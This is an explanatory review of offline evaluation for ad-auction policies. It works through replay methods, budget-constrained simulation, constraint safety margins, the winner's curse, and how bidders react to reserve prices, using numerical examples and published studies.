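The production test used Meta's existing ranking policy and five candidates, each of which had served part of the live traffic in an A/B test. The researchers took 50 random subsamples of the data and checked how often each method picked the candidate with the highest live click rate. A random guess would be right 20% of the time. The paper's average value errors include the existing policy, where inverse propensity scoring and the doubly robust methods have no error by construction. The averages below therefore cover only the five candidates.

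| Method | Picked the best candidate | Average error in click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse propensity scoring | 24% | 5.0% |
| Response model, unweighted | 36% | 14.0% |
| Response model, weighted towards all candidates | 40% | 11.5% |
| Separate weighted model for each candidate | 24% | 12.0% |
| Doubly robust, unweighted model | 38% | 2.3% |
| Doubly robust, weighted model | 44% | 2.5% |

Even the best method was wrong more often than right. The candidates were almost tied. The weighted response model put its winner only 0.15% ahead of the runner-up on average (95% interval −0.31% to 0.60%), and the estimated top two swapped places in 24 of the 50 subsamples. Malmir and colleagues conclude that offline evaluation can't tell these two apart and that the set should go to an A/B test. The comparison of methods is also uncertain, because 40% and 44% are 20 and 22 of the 50 subsamples, all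 drawn from the same data.

Inverse propensity scoring estimated click rates much more accurately than the weighted response model but was worse at finding the best candidate. This may be because its errors were uneven, at about 2% for two candidates and about 7% for the other three. The unweighted response model was off by 13% to 15% for all five candidates and by 14% for the old policy, which suggests that most of its error came from getting the overall level of clicks wrong.

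Suppose two candidates have true click rates of 4.00% and 4.04%. A model that overestimates both by 14% predicts 4.56% and 4.61%, which ranks them correctly. A second method that underestimates the first by 2% and the second by 7% predicts 3.92% and 3.76%, which ranks the worse candidate first. The second method is better for forecasting next month's revenue because its errors are smaller, but the model is better for choosing which candidate to launch.

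Picking the wrong candidate matters less if it is nearly as good as the best one. The weighted response model picked the best candidate in only 40% of subsamples, but the average loss in click rate from its choices was less than a third of the loss from those made by inverse propensity scoring.

Radwan and colleagues had already made this distinction in their measure of accuracy. They divide each candidate's estimated gain by its real gain and measure how much this ratio varies between candidates. If the real gains are 2%, 4% and 6% and the estimates are 1%, 2% and 3%, the ratio is always one half. These estimates are too small, but they rank the candidates correctly and get the best possible score because the ratio doesn't vary. In a completed A/B test with seven variants, an earlier form of weighted training improved the score by 17.6% over an unweighted model.

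Another option is to estimate the difference between two policies directly. *Δ-OPE* (2024) shows that this can require less data than estimating each policy's value, because the two estimates often share much of their random error.

### Learning from earlier A/B tests

Past live tests can also supply some of the missing information. In *Off-Policy Evaluation and Counterfactual Methods in Dynamic Auction Environments*, Guha and Pathak (2025) studied three rules, X, Y and Z, for how much a bidder should pay in an auction. Earlier tests had compared X with Y and X with Z, under different conditions, and they wanted to know whether those tests could predict the result of a direct comparison of Y and Z.

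They trained a model to imitate each rule by predicting what it would pay in a given situation. Then they used the imitation of Y to estimate what would have happened if Y had replaced X in the test against Z. Compared with the results of a real test of Y against Z, the estimate got the direction of the changes right but was less reliable on their size.

Payments are easier to compare than ads because they are numbers. A logged payment of 1.02 is good evidence of what a payment of 1.00 would have achieved. Giving more weight to nearby payments cut the error by around 20% compared with sorting payments into bins. Ads have no such natural distance between them, so Meta's classifier has to learn which impressions are typical of which policy.

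The evidence comes from a single set of three rules, and the two forecasts built from the earlier tests differed on one measure, reach, which is similar to the number of views. Z was ahead of Y in the first forecast and slightly behind in the second.

Malmir, Nassif and colleagues (2026), in *Impression Share Prediction*, used A/B tests of 150 ranking models at Meta to forecast how a new model would divide impressions between goals such as clicks and video views. For models already in the training data, the forecasts had 49% less error than assuming the average division. For new models in their first hour of service, the same method did 20.5% worse than that assumption, because the ad system's state still reflected the previous model. A neural network that also used the previous two hours of data did 22% better than the assumption. Both methods used some data from the new model's first live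 impressions, so neither forecast was made entirely before the model went live.

### Giving a range or leaving the choice open

When overlap fails, an operator can report a range instead of a single number, as Bottou and colleagues did with their inner interval at Bing. In *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023) split a candidate's value into the part the log covers and the part it doesn't. Suppose the covered part contributes 3.8 percentage points to the click rate, and the log has no data on how the other 5% of visitors would respond. The candidate's click rate is then between 3.8% and 8.8%.

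Khan and colleagues narrow the range by assuming that similar people respond similarly. Under this assumption, the expected outcome can change by at most L for each unit of distance between two people's recorded characteristics. If the nearest covered visitors click 4% of the time, and L times the distance is 2 percentage points, the uncovered visitors click between 2% and 6% of the time. The range for the whole policy then shrinks to between 3.9% and 4.1%.

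The result depends heavily on L, which the operator must choose. The operator can sometimes tell from the log that L is too small, but a short log may not contain enough data for this. In a test on a public dataset, the fitted model satisfied a limit of L = 2 in every sample of 4,000 examples but in only 11% of samples of 10,000. The ranges also don't account for sampling error. Even with no assumption about similarity, they came within 1 point of containing the true value in only 75% of samples of 1,000 examples, and in 99% of samples of 10,000.

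Shekhar and Howard use uncertainty to sort candidates into three groups. They calculate an interval for each candidate's gain, widened to allow for the number of candidates. A candidate is "dominated" if its upper limit is below the highest lower limit among all the candidates. A candidate with enough support and no sign of harm to any group of advertisers or sites is "certified" as worth a live test, and the rest are "unresolved".

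In their example, policy A has an estimated gain of 1 and an interval from 0.9 to 1.1, while policy B has an estimated gain of 1.2 and an interval from 0 to 2.4. Ranking by the estimates selects B, although its true gain is only 0.8. Ranking by the lower limits selects A but doesn't rule out that B is better.

They applied the procedure to 19 reserve-price rules, using 53 million auctions from iPinYou, a Chinese ad-buying company. It certified one rule, left one unresolved and eliminated 17. The certified rule had a replayed gain of 47.7%, with a lower limit of 40.7%. On 10.6 million auctions from a later season, its replayed gain was 43.9%.

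Even this log had little data on some questions. For the median rule, 225 auctions had a top bid within one price unit of the new reserve. Those auctions show how many sales a slightly higher reserve would lose. The third- and fourth-ranked rules had lower limits only 0.07 percentage points apart, so their order means very little.

By the same reasoning, the log doesn't settle which of Meta's top two candidates is better, because the interval for the difference between them includes zero. The interval is also narrow, so choosing the wrong one would probably make little difference. A candidate is riskier if its range is wide because the log doesn't cover its choices. For such a candidate, the operator can run an A/B test or change what the old policy shows. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) studies the second approach, specifically how to set the old policy's probabilities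 so that later estimates have less bias and variance.

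## Budgets and other constraints

An ad platform trying to raise revenue usually has to meet other requirements too, such as keeping each campaign within its budget, filling a minimum share of its slots or stopping the click rate from falling. A *constraint metric* is a quantity that must stay within a limit while the operator improves something else. Average revenue is comparatively easy to replay, because the operator can run each auction separately and average the results. The operator can't treat auctions separately when campaigns have budgets, because the money a campaign spends in one auction affects whether it can bid in later ones.

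Suppose two campaigns compete in 100 first-price auctions, in which the winner pays its own bid. Campaign A always bids 2 and has a budget of 100. Campaign B always bids 1 and has no budget limit. A wins the first 50 auctions and runs out of money, then B wins the other 50, so revenue is 100 + 50 = 150. The operator wants to know what would happen if a new rule doubled A's bids, assuming that neither advertiser reacts.

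| How the replay treats A's budget | Revenue, old rule | Revenue, new rule | Forecast gain | A's spend, new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it in both runs | 200 | 400 | 100% | 400 |
| Keeps A active exactly when the log shows it active | 150 | 250 | 67% | 200 |
| Enforces it auction by auction | 150 | 175 | 17% | 100 |

Only the last forecast is right. At 4 per auction, A can afford 25 wins, and B takes the other 75. A pays 100 under either rule, so the whole gain comes from B, while A gets half as many ads for its money.

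The 67% forecast is an easy mistake to make because that replay reproduces the old log perfectly. Capping A's bill at 100 after the replay doesn't fix the forecast. Predicted revenue would then be 100 + 50 = 150, a gain of zero, because the replay would still give B only the last 50 auctions.

The log may also stop too early. If it contains no bids from A after auction 50, the operator can't replay a rule that would make A's money last longer. Wei and colleagues built their replay system at Alibaba partly for this reason. It first lifts the budget limits to recover every candidate ad, then applies them again when it decides which ads to show.

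### Finding out when each campaign runs dry

In *Counterfactual simulations for large scale systems with burnout variables*, Benjamin Heymann writes the process as two equations. For each campaign, s is the amount spent so far, b is the budget, and a records whether the campaign is active:

aₙ = 1 if sₙ < b, otherwise 0

sₙ = sₙ₋₁ + f(eₙ, aₙ₋₁)

Here eₙ is the nth auction, and f is the auction rule, which gives each campaign's spending for a given set of active campaigns. An operator that can compute a new f for any auction and any active set can replay the auctions under the new rule by starting at s₀ = 0 and working forwards. But the auctions must be run in order, so adding machines doesn't make the replay faster.

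One shortcut is to replay every tenth auction with a tenth of the budget and multiply the result by ten. In the example, A would have a budget of 10 for ten auctions. It wins three, because it has spent only 8 after the second, and B wins the other seven. Revenue is 19, or 190 after scaling, but the right answer is 175. With every twentieth auction, the answer is 220. A real campaign's budget covers far more than 25 ads, but sampling still makes each purchase larger relative to the budget. A small sample may also contain few of the searches that a particular campaign targets. If these errors change when one campaign runs out of money, its rivals win different auctions and run out at different times too. This is probably why sampling did so badly in Heymann's simulations.

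His alternative relies on finishing times being the only link between auctions. If the operator knows that A stops after auction 25, it knows who is active in every auction, and a thousand machines can run the auctions in any order.

The simplest version finds the times one by one. It divides each campaign's remaining budget by its estimated average spending per auction to see which will run out first, then jumps ahead to that point, removes the campaign and repeats. For A, the division gives 100 / 4 = 25 auctions. With many campaigns, this version needs too many rounds to be practical.

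A faster version, SORT2AGGREGATE, estimates all the times together. Each campaign gets a number π between 0 and 1, the share of the day for which it has money. The program goes through a small sample of auctions several times, letting each campaign take part with probability π. After each auction, it makes the adjustment

π ← π + η(b/N − s)

where b/N is the campaign's budget divided by the number of auctions, s is now its spending in that one auction, and η is a small step size. A's budget comes to 1 per auction, and it spends 4 whenever it takes part. Its π therefore falls until 4π = 1, so π = 0.25 and A stops at auction 25. A single parallel pass over the full log then gives the totals. Mistakes in the times show up at this stage. If the estimate had been auction 30, A's total would come to 120, which is over its budget.

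Heymann's formula for computing time implies that 1,000 processors making 100 passes over a 0.1% sample would finish about 900 times as fast as replaying the log in order.

### How far the error can spread

Heymann proves an error bound for the version that finds the times one by one. It rests on three assumptions:

- The auctions arrive in random order.
- No auction costs a campaign more than C/N, where C is a constant and N is the number of auctions.
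- When a campaign drops out, any other campaign's spending rises by at most γ times what the first one was spending, plus a small amount ε. This has to hold with probability 1 − δ.

If K campaigns run out of money, the error in any campaign's total spending is then at most

(1 + γ)^K · (C/N + t + γε + ε)

with probability at least 1 − δ − 2K·exp(−2Nt²/C²). The operator chooses t, and a longer log allows a smaller t at the same level of confidence.

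The first factor accounts for an error in one finishing time carrying over into later ones, and this factor can be very large. In the example, B starts spending 1 when A stops spending 4, so γ is 0.25. If 50 campaigns ran out in a market with that γ, the factor would be about 70,000 and the bound would be useless. Heymann argues that γ should be inversely proportional to the number of campaigns when none of them dominates. With γ = 1/50, the factor for 50 campaigns is 2.7.

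The assumption that traffic arrives in random order is the hardest to accept in practice. If A's customers shop in the evening, A's average spending over the whole day poorly predicts when its budget will run out.

Heymann tested the method on a million artificial first-price auctions with 100 campaigns, about half of which used up their budgets. The results were extremely close to those of a full replay in order. A second test used one day of advertisers' bids on about 1,000 Yahoo keywords, and raised the number of auctions from 100,000 to 150,000 while keeping every budget at 2,000. SORT2AGGREGATE predicted each campaign's spending better than either repeating the first day's figures or scaling them up by 50%. Scaling fails because a campaign that had already spent its whole budget can't spend more. Neither test had a live market to compare with, so the results show that the fast replay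 matches the slow one, but not that either would forecast a real launch.

### A live test can get budgets wrong too

An A/B test can mislead as a check on a budget forecast, because its two arms usually draw on the same budgets. Suppose the operator applies the new rule to every odd-numbered auction. A runs out of money after auction 33, having paid 4 in each of 17 new-rule auctions and 2 in each of 16 old-rule auctions. B wins the rest and pays 1 in each. The new rule's auctions bring in 68 + 33 = 101 and the old rule's bring in 32 + 34 = 66, an apparent gain of 53%. Much of that gain is money that A would otherwise have spent under the old rule. Because 53% is closer to the wrong forecast of 67% than to the right one of 17%, an operator that trusted the test would prefer the wrong forecast.

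*Trustworthy Online Marketplace Experimentation with Budget-split Design* (Liu, Mao and Kang, 2020) describes LinkedIn's solution, which is to split each campaign's budget along with the audience. In the example, each arm would have 50 auctions and 50 of A's money. The old rule would earn 75 and the new one 87, a gain of 16%. On two LinkedIn marketplaces, tests with shared budgets typically overstated effects by one to two times. The split design assumes that a market with half the people and half the money behaves like the whole market, which is more plausible with millions of users than with thousands.

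Sharing a budget between the arms of an experiment doesn't always bias the result. Basse, Azari Soufiani and Lambert (2016), in *Randomization and The Pernicious Effects of Limited Budgets on Auction Experiments*, study advertisers who can handle only a limited number of ad requests. If the exchange drops the excess requests at random, without looking at bids, a higher bid doesn't use up the allowance any faster. They prove that a test of bidding rules is then unbiased, provided that everyone in an auction is in the same arm. For tests that change how the exchange drops requests, their simulations showed a large bias with a shared allowance and a much smaller one with separate allowances.

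*Interference Among First-Price Pacing Equilibria* (2024) states that companies can run very few tests with split budgets, and proposes running several at once in separate parts of the market. Some interference remains because some buyers are active in more than one part. Because these tests are scarce, an accurate replay is more valuable but also harder to check.

### Searching for the best setting within the limits

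Bai and colleagues used their replay system at Alibaba to maximise revenue subject to limits on the click rate, the price per click, the share of slots filled, the purchase rate and the advertisers' cost per purchase. Tuning the ranking rule directly is difficult because a tiny adjustment can reorder the ads and change revenue abruptly. They instead assigned probabilities to fixed settings of the rule. Expected revenue and clicks change smoothly with these probabilities, so a standard solver can find the best mixture.

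Suppose one setting raises revenue by 3% and lowers clicks by 1%, and another lowers revenue by 1% and raises clicks by 3%. If clicks have to rise by at least 1%, the best mixture uses each setting half the time, and both revenue and clicks rise by 1%. Using the first setting more often would raise revenue further, but clicks would then rise by less than 1%.

The team solved the problem with several sets of limits and tested the solutions live.

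| Required rise in click rate | Allowed change in price per click | Live click rate | Live price per click | Live revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −1% to 0 | +1.37% | −0.91% | +0.387% |
| 1.5% | −1% to 0 | +1.35% | −0.89% | +0.378% |
| 1.5% | −2% to 0 | +1.69% | −1.38% | +0.146% |
| 2% | −2% to 0 | +1.96% | −1.72% | −0.074% |
| 2.5% | −2% to 0 | +2.28% | −2.11% | −0.219% |

Three of the five solutions missed their click target. The last one also broke the price limit and lowered the purchase rate by 0.05%, which the constraints did not allow. Revenue fell as the click target rose, and no mixture could reach a 3% target even in replay.

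These limits apply to the market as a whole. Wei and colleagues add a budget for each campaign by putting a price on it. When their system compares possible sets of ads for a page, it takes the revenue from each set and subtracts each campaign's cost multiplied by the price of its budget. In the two-campaign example under the new rule, the price of A's budget is 0.75, because one more unit of budget would let A pay 1 more but B would lose a quarter of an auction, worth 0.25. A's bid of 4 is then worth 4 − 0.75 × 4 = 1, the same as B's, so the system can save A's money for later without losing revenue.

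They calculated the prices from one day's log and used them to replay another day. The targets were 15% more clicks for campaigns meant to get clicks and 30% more purchases for those meant to get purchases, compared with letting every campaign bid until its budget ran out. The gains on the second day were 13.9% and 28.3%. Both days ran in the same simulator, so the shortfalls probably come from differences between the days.

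### When the best setting sits on the limit

Missed targets of this kind are normal. In replay, the Alibaba solution in the second row of the table had just met its click target.

When loosening a constraint would improve the objective, an optimiser will choose a setting whose estimated value is at the limit. The true value differs from the limit by the error in the estimate, so if the error is symmetric, the setting violates the constraint half the time. Xue, Sun and Yurochkin (2023), in *Calibrated Data-Dependent Constraints with Exact Satisfaction Guarantees*, prove that the probability of a violation approaches one half as the data grows. A longer log makes the violations smaller but not rarer. If the errors are independent, the chance of meeting every limit is 25% with two limits and about 3% with five.

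The usual remedy is to aim for a stricter limit than the real one. For a quantity that has to stay below a limit, the operator requires

estimate + z · σ/√n ≤ limit

where σ/√n is the standard error and z is 1.64 for 95% confidence. For a quantity that has to stay above a limit, it subtracts the margin instead. Suppose a publisher has to fill 90% of its slots and replays 10,000 independent auctions. The standard error is 0.3 percentage points, so it should look for a setting that fills about 90.5% in replay. Xue and colleagues tried a version of this on a model that predicts people's incomes, with a limit on how much its predictions could differ between men and women. Without a margin, the model broke the limit in about half of 100 runs. A margin set for 95% confidence worked about as often as intended and raised the error rate by around 2%.

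*Combating Conservativeness in Data-Driven Optimization under Uncertainty* (2019) also concludes that some margin is unavoidable. Its size should depend on the setting, because a margin wide enough for the noisiest setting loses revenue unnecessarily in the others.

Budgets make the margin larger because auctions that share a budget aren't independent. If budgets reset every night, the operator should count days rather than auctions. Suppose it replays four days and the click rate varies between them with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. The standard error is then 0.2 points, and with so few days z should be 2.35, so the margin is 0.47 points no matter how many auctions each day contains.

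### When many settings compete

This margin is right for a setting the operator picked in advance. A search through many settings tends to favor those whose forecast errors make them look better than they are. If 100 settings have no effect on revenue and each forecast has an independent error of about 0.5%, the best forecast will show a gain of about 1.25%. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) traces this effect to research on managers' decisions, which described it as "post-decision surprise" in 1984 and the "optimizer's curse" in 2006.

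The same thing happens with limits. If 100 settings all break a limit by one standard error, about 16 will appear to comply by luck. If breaking the limit improves the objective, as at Alibaba, where looser click targets raised revenue, the optimiser will tend to choose one of those 16. An ordinary safety margin may not prevent this. Without the bonus for spreading the probabilities, the Alibaba solution beat its 1.5% click target by more than a percentage point in replay but reached only about half the target live.

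Testing on held-out days removes this luck only if those days were used neither to choose the policy nor to train the response model. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (Li, 2026) studies rules that give something, such as a discount, to a fixed share of customers. Fitting and evaluating a rule on the same data made it look better than it was, and retraining only the response model on separate data increased this bias. Fitting the rule on one part of the data and evaluating it on another cut the bias by 58% to 92% in eight simulated cases, seven of which used the same set of people. This evaluates rules fitted to part of the data, so the result is only a guide to how the final rule, fitted to all of it, would perform.

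Errors in the response model can produce large false gains, even when a policy is evaluated on held-out days. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) simulated a programme that assigns refugees to cities to help them find work, designed so that no assignment could do better than a random one. The standard evaluation method, which relies on a predictive model, still reported gains of around 60%. The paper also shows that using separate models to choose and evaluate a policy doesn't solve the problem, because both can be wrong in the same direction about unfamiliar choices. Researchers who had evaluated a real refugee programme this way later established its gains without relying on a model. An ad platform can do something similar by reweighting randomised traffic from the held-out days.

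An operator can also refuse to launch a system until it has a high-confidence bound on the constraint itself. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies this to language models. The method uses part of the data to choose a candidate model and the rest to calculate an upper bound on its unsafe behaviour. If the bound is above the limit, the method returns "No Solution Found".

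Testing on a held-out half of the data makes the standard error 1.4 times as large, but testing every candidate on all the data requires much wider margins. Cho, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *SNPL*, chose among 2,949 policies for sending text messages, which had to keep more users without raising costs by more than 50%. With two limits and an accepted risk of 10%, the standard correction for that many tests needs a margin of about 4.1 standard errors, compared with 1.6 for a single policy. Their method draws up a shortlist, adding enough random noise to the selection that no single user's data can affect it much. It can then test the shortlist on the full data with a smaller correction, and it keeps the existing policy if nothing passes. It found an acceptable policy up to four times as often as the alternatives.

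The outcomes in that study came from a randomised experiment. If an operator calculates the same bounds from simulated clicks, the bounds cover chance variation but not the simulator's errors. The operator would need to widen them by the gaps it has seen between past forecasts and live results.

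## How bidders and users react, and what that means for launch

A log of the old policy can't contain behaviour that the new policy would cause. In the three-auction example, the seller earned 5.5, and replaying the log with a reserve of 3.5 gave a forecast of 7, a gain of 27%. Suppose the advertiser who bid 4 starts bidding 3 after the change. No bid now reaches the reserve in the second or third auction, so the seller earns 3.5, 36% less than under the old reserve. A longer log wouldn't have helped the seller foresee this, because every auction in it would have had the old reserve.

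### Why a bidder would lower its bid

In a single second-price auction with a fixed reserve, dropping the bid to 3 would be a mistake. The advertiser values the slot at 4 and could have bought it for 3.5, so the lower bid costs it 0.5. But Alcobendas, Diaz and colleagues (2023) note in *Optimizing Floors in First Price Auctions* that this rule requires a bidder with no budget constraint. Advertisers usually have budgets, and they bid in the same markets day after day.

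If the seller sets reserves from past bids, a low bid now can save money later. The advertiser loses 0.5 today but saves 1 in every later auction of the same kind if the seller responds by cutting the reserve to 2.5. *Thresholding at the monopoly price* (2018) works out a more refined strategy, in which the bidder bids more than its value on cheap slots so that a lower reserve becomes the most profitable one for the seller. The bidder then gets much more value for the same expected payment. If all bidders do this, they can recover everything the reserves cost them.

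Sellers can weaken this incentive by pooling many kinds of slot, so that one advertiser's bids hardly affect the reserve. According to *Dynamic Reserve Prices for Repeated Auctions* (2020), however, the pooled reserve may be wrong for individual kinds of slot.

A bidder may also react without trying to influence the seller. *Auction Design for ROI-Constrained Buyers* (Golrezaei, Lobel and Paes Leme, 2018) uses an experiment that randomised reserve prices on AdX, Google's ad exchange. A significant set of buyers lowered their bids when reserve prices went up. The paper shows that buyers would behave this way if they required a minimum return on their spending.

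Suppose every winner in the three-auction example requires at least 1.25 in value for each 1 it pays. The advertiser that values its slot at 4 gets a return of 4 at the old price of 1 but only 1.14 at a price of 3.5, so it bids below the reserve and loses the slot. The table applies this target to all three winners.

| Reserve | Revenue in replay | Revenue with the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (logged) | 5.5 | 5.5 |
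| 1.6 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| 2 | 7 | 5 |
| 3.5 | 7 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 |

A reserve of 4 has the best forecast but would lose 27% of revenue. The only new reserve in the table that raises revenue is 1.6, which has the lowest forecast of the four. This is a harsh version of the constraint, because advertisers that have to meet the target only on average would have more flexibility.

### Reactions in live markets

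Bidders sometimes react to a change by bidding more. In *Display Advertising Pricing in Exchange Markets*, Choi and Mela (2018) found that advertisers raised their bids after an experimental increase in reserves. They attribute this to advertisers needing a minimum number of impressions to reach enough people. A higher reserve shuts out low bids, so an advertiser has to bid more to keep winning enough impressions.

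Bids can also rise in first-price auctions, which most large exchanges adopted between 2018 and 2020. The winner pays its own bid, so bidders try to bid no more than they need to win. Alcobendas and colleagues describe an advertiser that values a slot at $3, faces a rival who values it at $1, and bids $2. If the seller replays this auction with a reserve of $2.50, no bid meets the reserve and the forecast revenue is zero. In a live auction, the advertiser would do better to raise its bid to $2.50 than to lose the slot, and the seller would earn 50 cents more than before.

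Yahoo's reserve system estimates how each buyer's bids shift with the reserve. Alcobendas and colleagues put its gain at 1.3% of annual revenue for display ads and 2.5% for video, compared with reserves that staff had set by hand without accounting for these shifts. *Reserve Prices in Internet Advertising Auctions* (Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2023) reports an earlier experiment on search ads, in which revenue rose substantially after Yahoo introduced reserves based on auction theory. Bidders' reactions therefore don't always cancel the gain from a higher reserve.

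*Optimizing Reserve Prices in Display Advertising Auctions* gives some of the best evidence that an operator can predict reactions. The researchers first experimented with reserves at a large publisher, where reserves raised revenue by 35% compared with no reserve. They then built a model of advertisers who need a minimum number of impressions. In a final experiment, revenue tended to be highest near the model's recommended reserves. But the model relied on the first experiment, so its predictions didn't come from an ordinary log.

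Reactions also take time. *Bidders' Responses to Auction Format Change in Internet Display Advertising Auctions* (2021) studies publishers that switched from second-price to first-price auctions at different dates. For the later switches, prices rose at first and then tended to fall back, apparently because bidders took time to learn how far to bid below their values. The estimated size of the fall depends on the statistical method. A test that covered only the first weeks would have overstated the lasting gain.

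### Working back from bids to values

One way to predict new bids is to infer what a slot is worth to each bidder, then calculate how that bidder would bid under the new rules. In a first-price auction, a bidder with value v that bids b wins with probability G(b), so its expected gain is (v − b) · G(b). If it has chosen the best bid, then

v = b + G(b) / g(b)

where g is the rate at which the chance of winning rises with the bid. The seller can estimate G and g from the log.

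Suppose two bidders compete, and each bidder's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 4. In *equilibrium*, where neither bidder could gain by changing only its own strategy, each bids half its value. The logged bids therefore run from 0 to 2, and average revenue is 1.33. For a bid of 1.5, G is 0.75 and g is 0.5, which gives the correct value of 3.

If the seller replays these bids with a reserve of 2, it forecasts no revenue, because no bid exceeds 2. Once the bidders adjust, the one with a value of 3 bids 2.17, and average revenue is 1.67, 25% more than before the change.

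Estimating g is the difficult part and usually takes some tuning. *Mechanism Redesign* (Chawla, Hartline and Nekipelov, 2017) avoids estimating g by calculating the new auction's revenue directly as a weighted sum of the sorted bids from the old one. The weights depend only on the rules of the two auctions, and the error shrinks with the square root of the number of bids.

The method covers auctions for ranked positions in which either the winners or all bidders pay their bids. It doesn't apply directly to the pricing rule that Google used for search ads. It also doesn't work on logs from auctions with reserve prices, because a reserve treats bidders with different values alike and no later calculation can separate them. The method is better suited to questions such as how many ads to show above the search results.

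These methods require strong assumptions about rationality. Chawla and colleagues assume that bidders' values are independent draws from one distribution, that every bidder knows this distribution, and that they bid in equilibrium. The distribution must also stay the same after the change. If an advertiser bids by a rule of thumb, the formula will give the wrong value for it. *Inference on Auctions with Weak Assumptions on Information* (2017) relaxes the assumption about what bidders know but still requires equilibrium under both the old and new rules.

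### Small steps from a settled market

Bottou and colleagues propose a method for small changes. They assume the operator changes a setting slowly enough that advertisers always have time to settle on their best bids, and they ask how one more small step would shift those bids.

The operator first measures how many more clicks an advertiser would get with a slightly higher bid, and how much more the advertiser would pay. The operator can't raise bids at random, because advertisers expect prices based on the bids they made. But Bing ranks ads by the bid multiplied by the estimated click probability, so multiplying the estimate by a random factor changes the page just as multiplying the bid would.

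The results give an estimate of what a click is worth to the advertiser, because at the best bid the last few clicks cost what they are worth. If raising that bid slightly would bring 4 more clicks for $8 more, a click is worth about $2.

The operator then calculates how all the advertisers would adjust their bids together, since each adjustment changes the best bids of the others. The effect of a small change dθ on revenue Y is

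dY = (∂Y/∂θ + Σ Ξₐ · ∂Y/∂bₐ) dθ

The first term is the effect with fixed bids. In the sum, bₐ is advertiser a's bid and Ξₐ is the rate at which that bid changes with the setting. Suppose a 1% rise in reserves would increase revenue by 0.5% if bids stayed fixed, but three advertisers each respond by cutting their bids by 0.4%. If each 1% cut by one advertiser lowers revenue by 0.2%, the three cuts together lower it by 0.24%, leaving a gain of 0.26%.

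This method can work even if advertisers aren't perfectly rational, as long as the active ones have tried small variations and kept the bids that worked best. It can't predict how advertisers whose ads rarely appear will react, or who might start bidding after the change. It also doesn't justify a jump in the reserve from 0.5 to 3.5.

Bottou and colleagues say the same approach could include users, but the operator would first need experiments that vary the quality of the ads and measure how people respond. Bids give some indication of what advertisers want, but a user who is losing patience with the ads may leave no sign of it in the log until they stop visiting.

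### A 47.7% gain in replay

In *Decision Support for Marketplace Policies under Incomplete Evidence*, Shekhar and Howard ask what an operator should do with a very good replay result. For a new reserve f in each auction, their replay revenue per auction is

V = (1/n) Σ D · 1{b ≥ f} · max(p, f)

where D is 1 if the log shows a sale and 0 otherwise, b is the logged bid and p is the price paid. The middle term is 1 if the bid reaches the new reserve. A bid of 300 that paid 60 would pay 80 under a reserve of 80.

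The formula works only for higher reserves, partly because the log has no payments for unsold slots. Also, when the old reserve set the price of a sale, the second-highest bid was somewhere below it, and the log doesn't show how far a lower reserve would have reduced the price.

The rule that gained 47.7% on the iPinYou logs raises the reserve to the 75th percentile of logged reserves, but only if the bid exceeds the old reserve by at least 100. On the later season's logs, it gained 43.9% overall and between 40.0% and 61.2% on each of the nine days. The rule lost no sales in either replay.

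To see how much bidder reaction this gain could absorb, Shekhar and Howard suppose that reactions remove a share ρ of the new revenue. The gain disappears when

ρ = 0.477 / 1.477 = 32.3%

In the three-auction example, the same calculation gives 21%, and a single advertiser's lower bid removed 50%. The formula gives the threshold above which a reaction would be too large, but it doesn't predict the size of the reaction.

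The data give further reasons for doubt. *Real-Time Bidding Benchmarking with iPinYou Dataset* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2014) explains that the logs come from one buyer's system and contain the price only when that buyer won. The 22.9% of auctions that Shekhar and Howard count as filled are therefore the ones iPinYou won, and other buyers may have bought many of the remaining slots. The replay can't show how higher reserves would affect what those buyers pay.

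iPinYou's bids also didn't depend on the reserve. *Bid Optimization using Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2021) and *Real-time Bidding Strategy in Display Advertising* (2022) both report that the company bid a fixed 300 for every impression in the June 2013 logs, which are the ones behind the 47.7% figure. It paid about 78 on average. Replaying a reserve of 300 on those logs would keep every sale and raise revenue by about 280%, which no seller should expect from a real market. With such data, losing no sales in replay is weak evidence that a reserve is safe.

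The winning rule also depends on the bid it prices. Suppose the old reserve is 20, the 75th percentile is 80 and the best rival bids 30. An advertiser that bids 300 triggers the higher reserve and pays 80. If it bids 110, its bid is only 90 above the old reserve, so the reserve stays at 20 and it pays 30. A seller that has to announce the reserve before receiving bids, as Yahoo does, couldn't use the rule. It would have to predict the bid from earlier ones, which would give advertisers a reason to bid less.

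Under Shekhar and Howard's framework, the operator launches a policy that has passed every check, including a live one, and tests a policy that lacks only the live evidence. The operator holds a policy with mixed evidence, and redesigns one that fails a basic check or whose outcomes can't be measured properly. The framework puts the 47.7% rule among the policies to test, because the logs contain neither the probabilities of different reserves nor any reaction to them.

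The researchers also compared the framework with five simpler procedures, such as ranking by replay alone, and all five would have launched the same rule. This is a weak test, because the researchers defined the simpler procedures as launching whichever rule ranked first. They also had no live result to check the forecast or the recommendation against. If the rule does need the current bid, redesigning it before using traffic on a test seems better.

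### When the live test is wrong too

An ordinary A/B test can also overstate a gain when its two arms share budgets, as it did for campaigns A and B. *A Practical Guide to Budget Pacing Algorithms in Digital Advertising* (2025) describes a similar problem that arises when the operator randomises campaigns instead of users, because the campaigns with the more aggressive strategy take auctions from the others.

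Reserve tests can go wrong even when bidders have no budgets, because a higher reserve for one bidder changes the competition that others face, as *Optimizing cluster-based randomized experiments under a monotonicity assumption* (2018) points out. *A Field Guide to Personalized Reserve Prices* (2016) compares applying the new reserve to some auctions with applying it to some bidders in all their auctions. Bidders are more likely to react in the second design, so the seller learns more about their behaviour.

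But it can misrepresent revenue. Suppose two advertisers bid 4 and 3, and a reserve of 3.5 applies only to the one that bid 3. If the seller rejects that bid before running the auction, the other advertiser pays nothing instead of 3. The other advertiser would pay 3.5 if the reserve applied to both. Even when bidders are similar, setting reserves for only some of them can bring in less revenue than setting none.

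A *switchback* test applies one policy to the whole market at a time and alternates between the two. The policies never draw on the same budget at the same time, but one can use up money that the other would have earned later. In the earlier example, campaign A has a budget of 100 and the new rule doubles its bids, for a true revenue gain of 17%. If the new rule covers the first 50 auctions of the day, revenue is 125 under the new rule and 50 under the old one. If it covers the last 50, revenue is 50 under the new rule and 100 under the old one.

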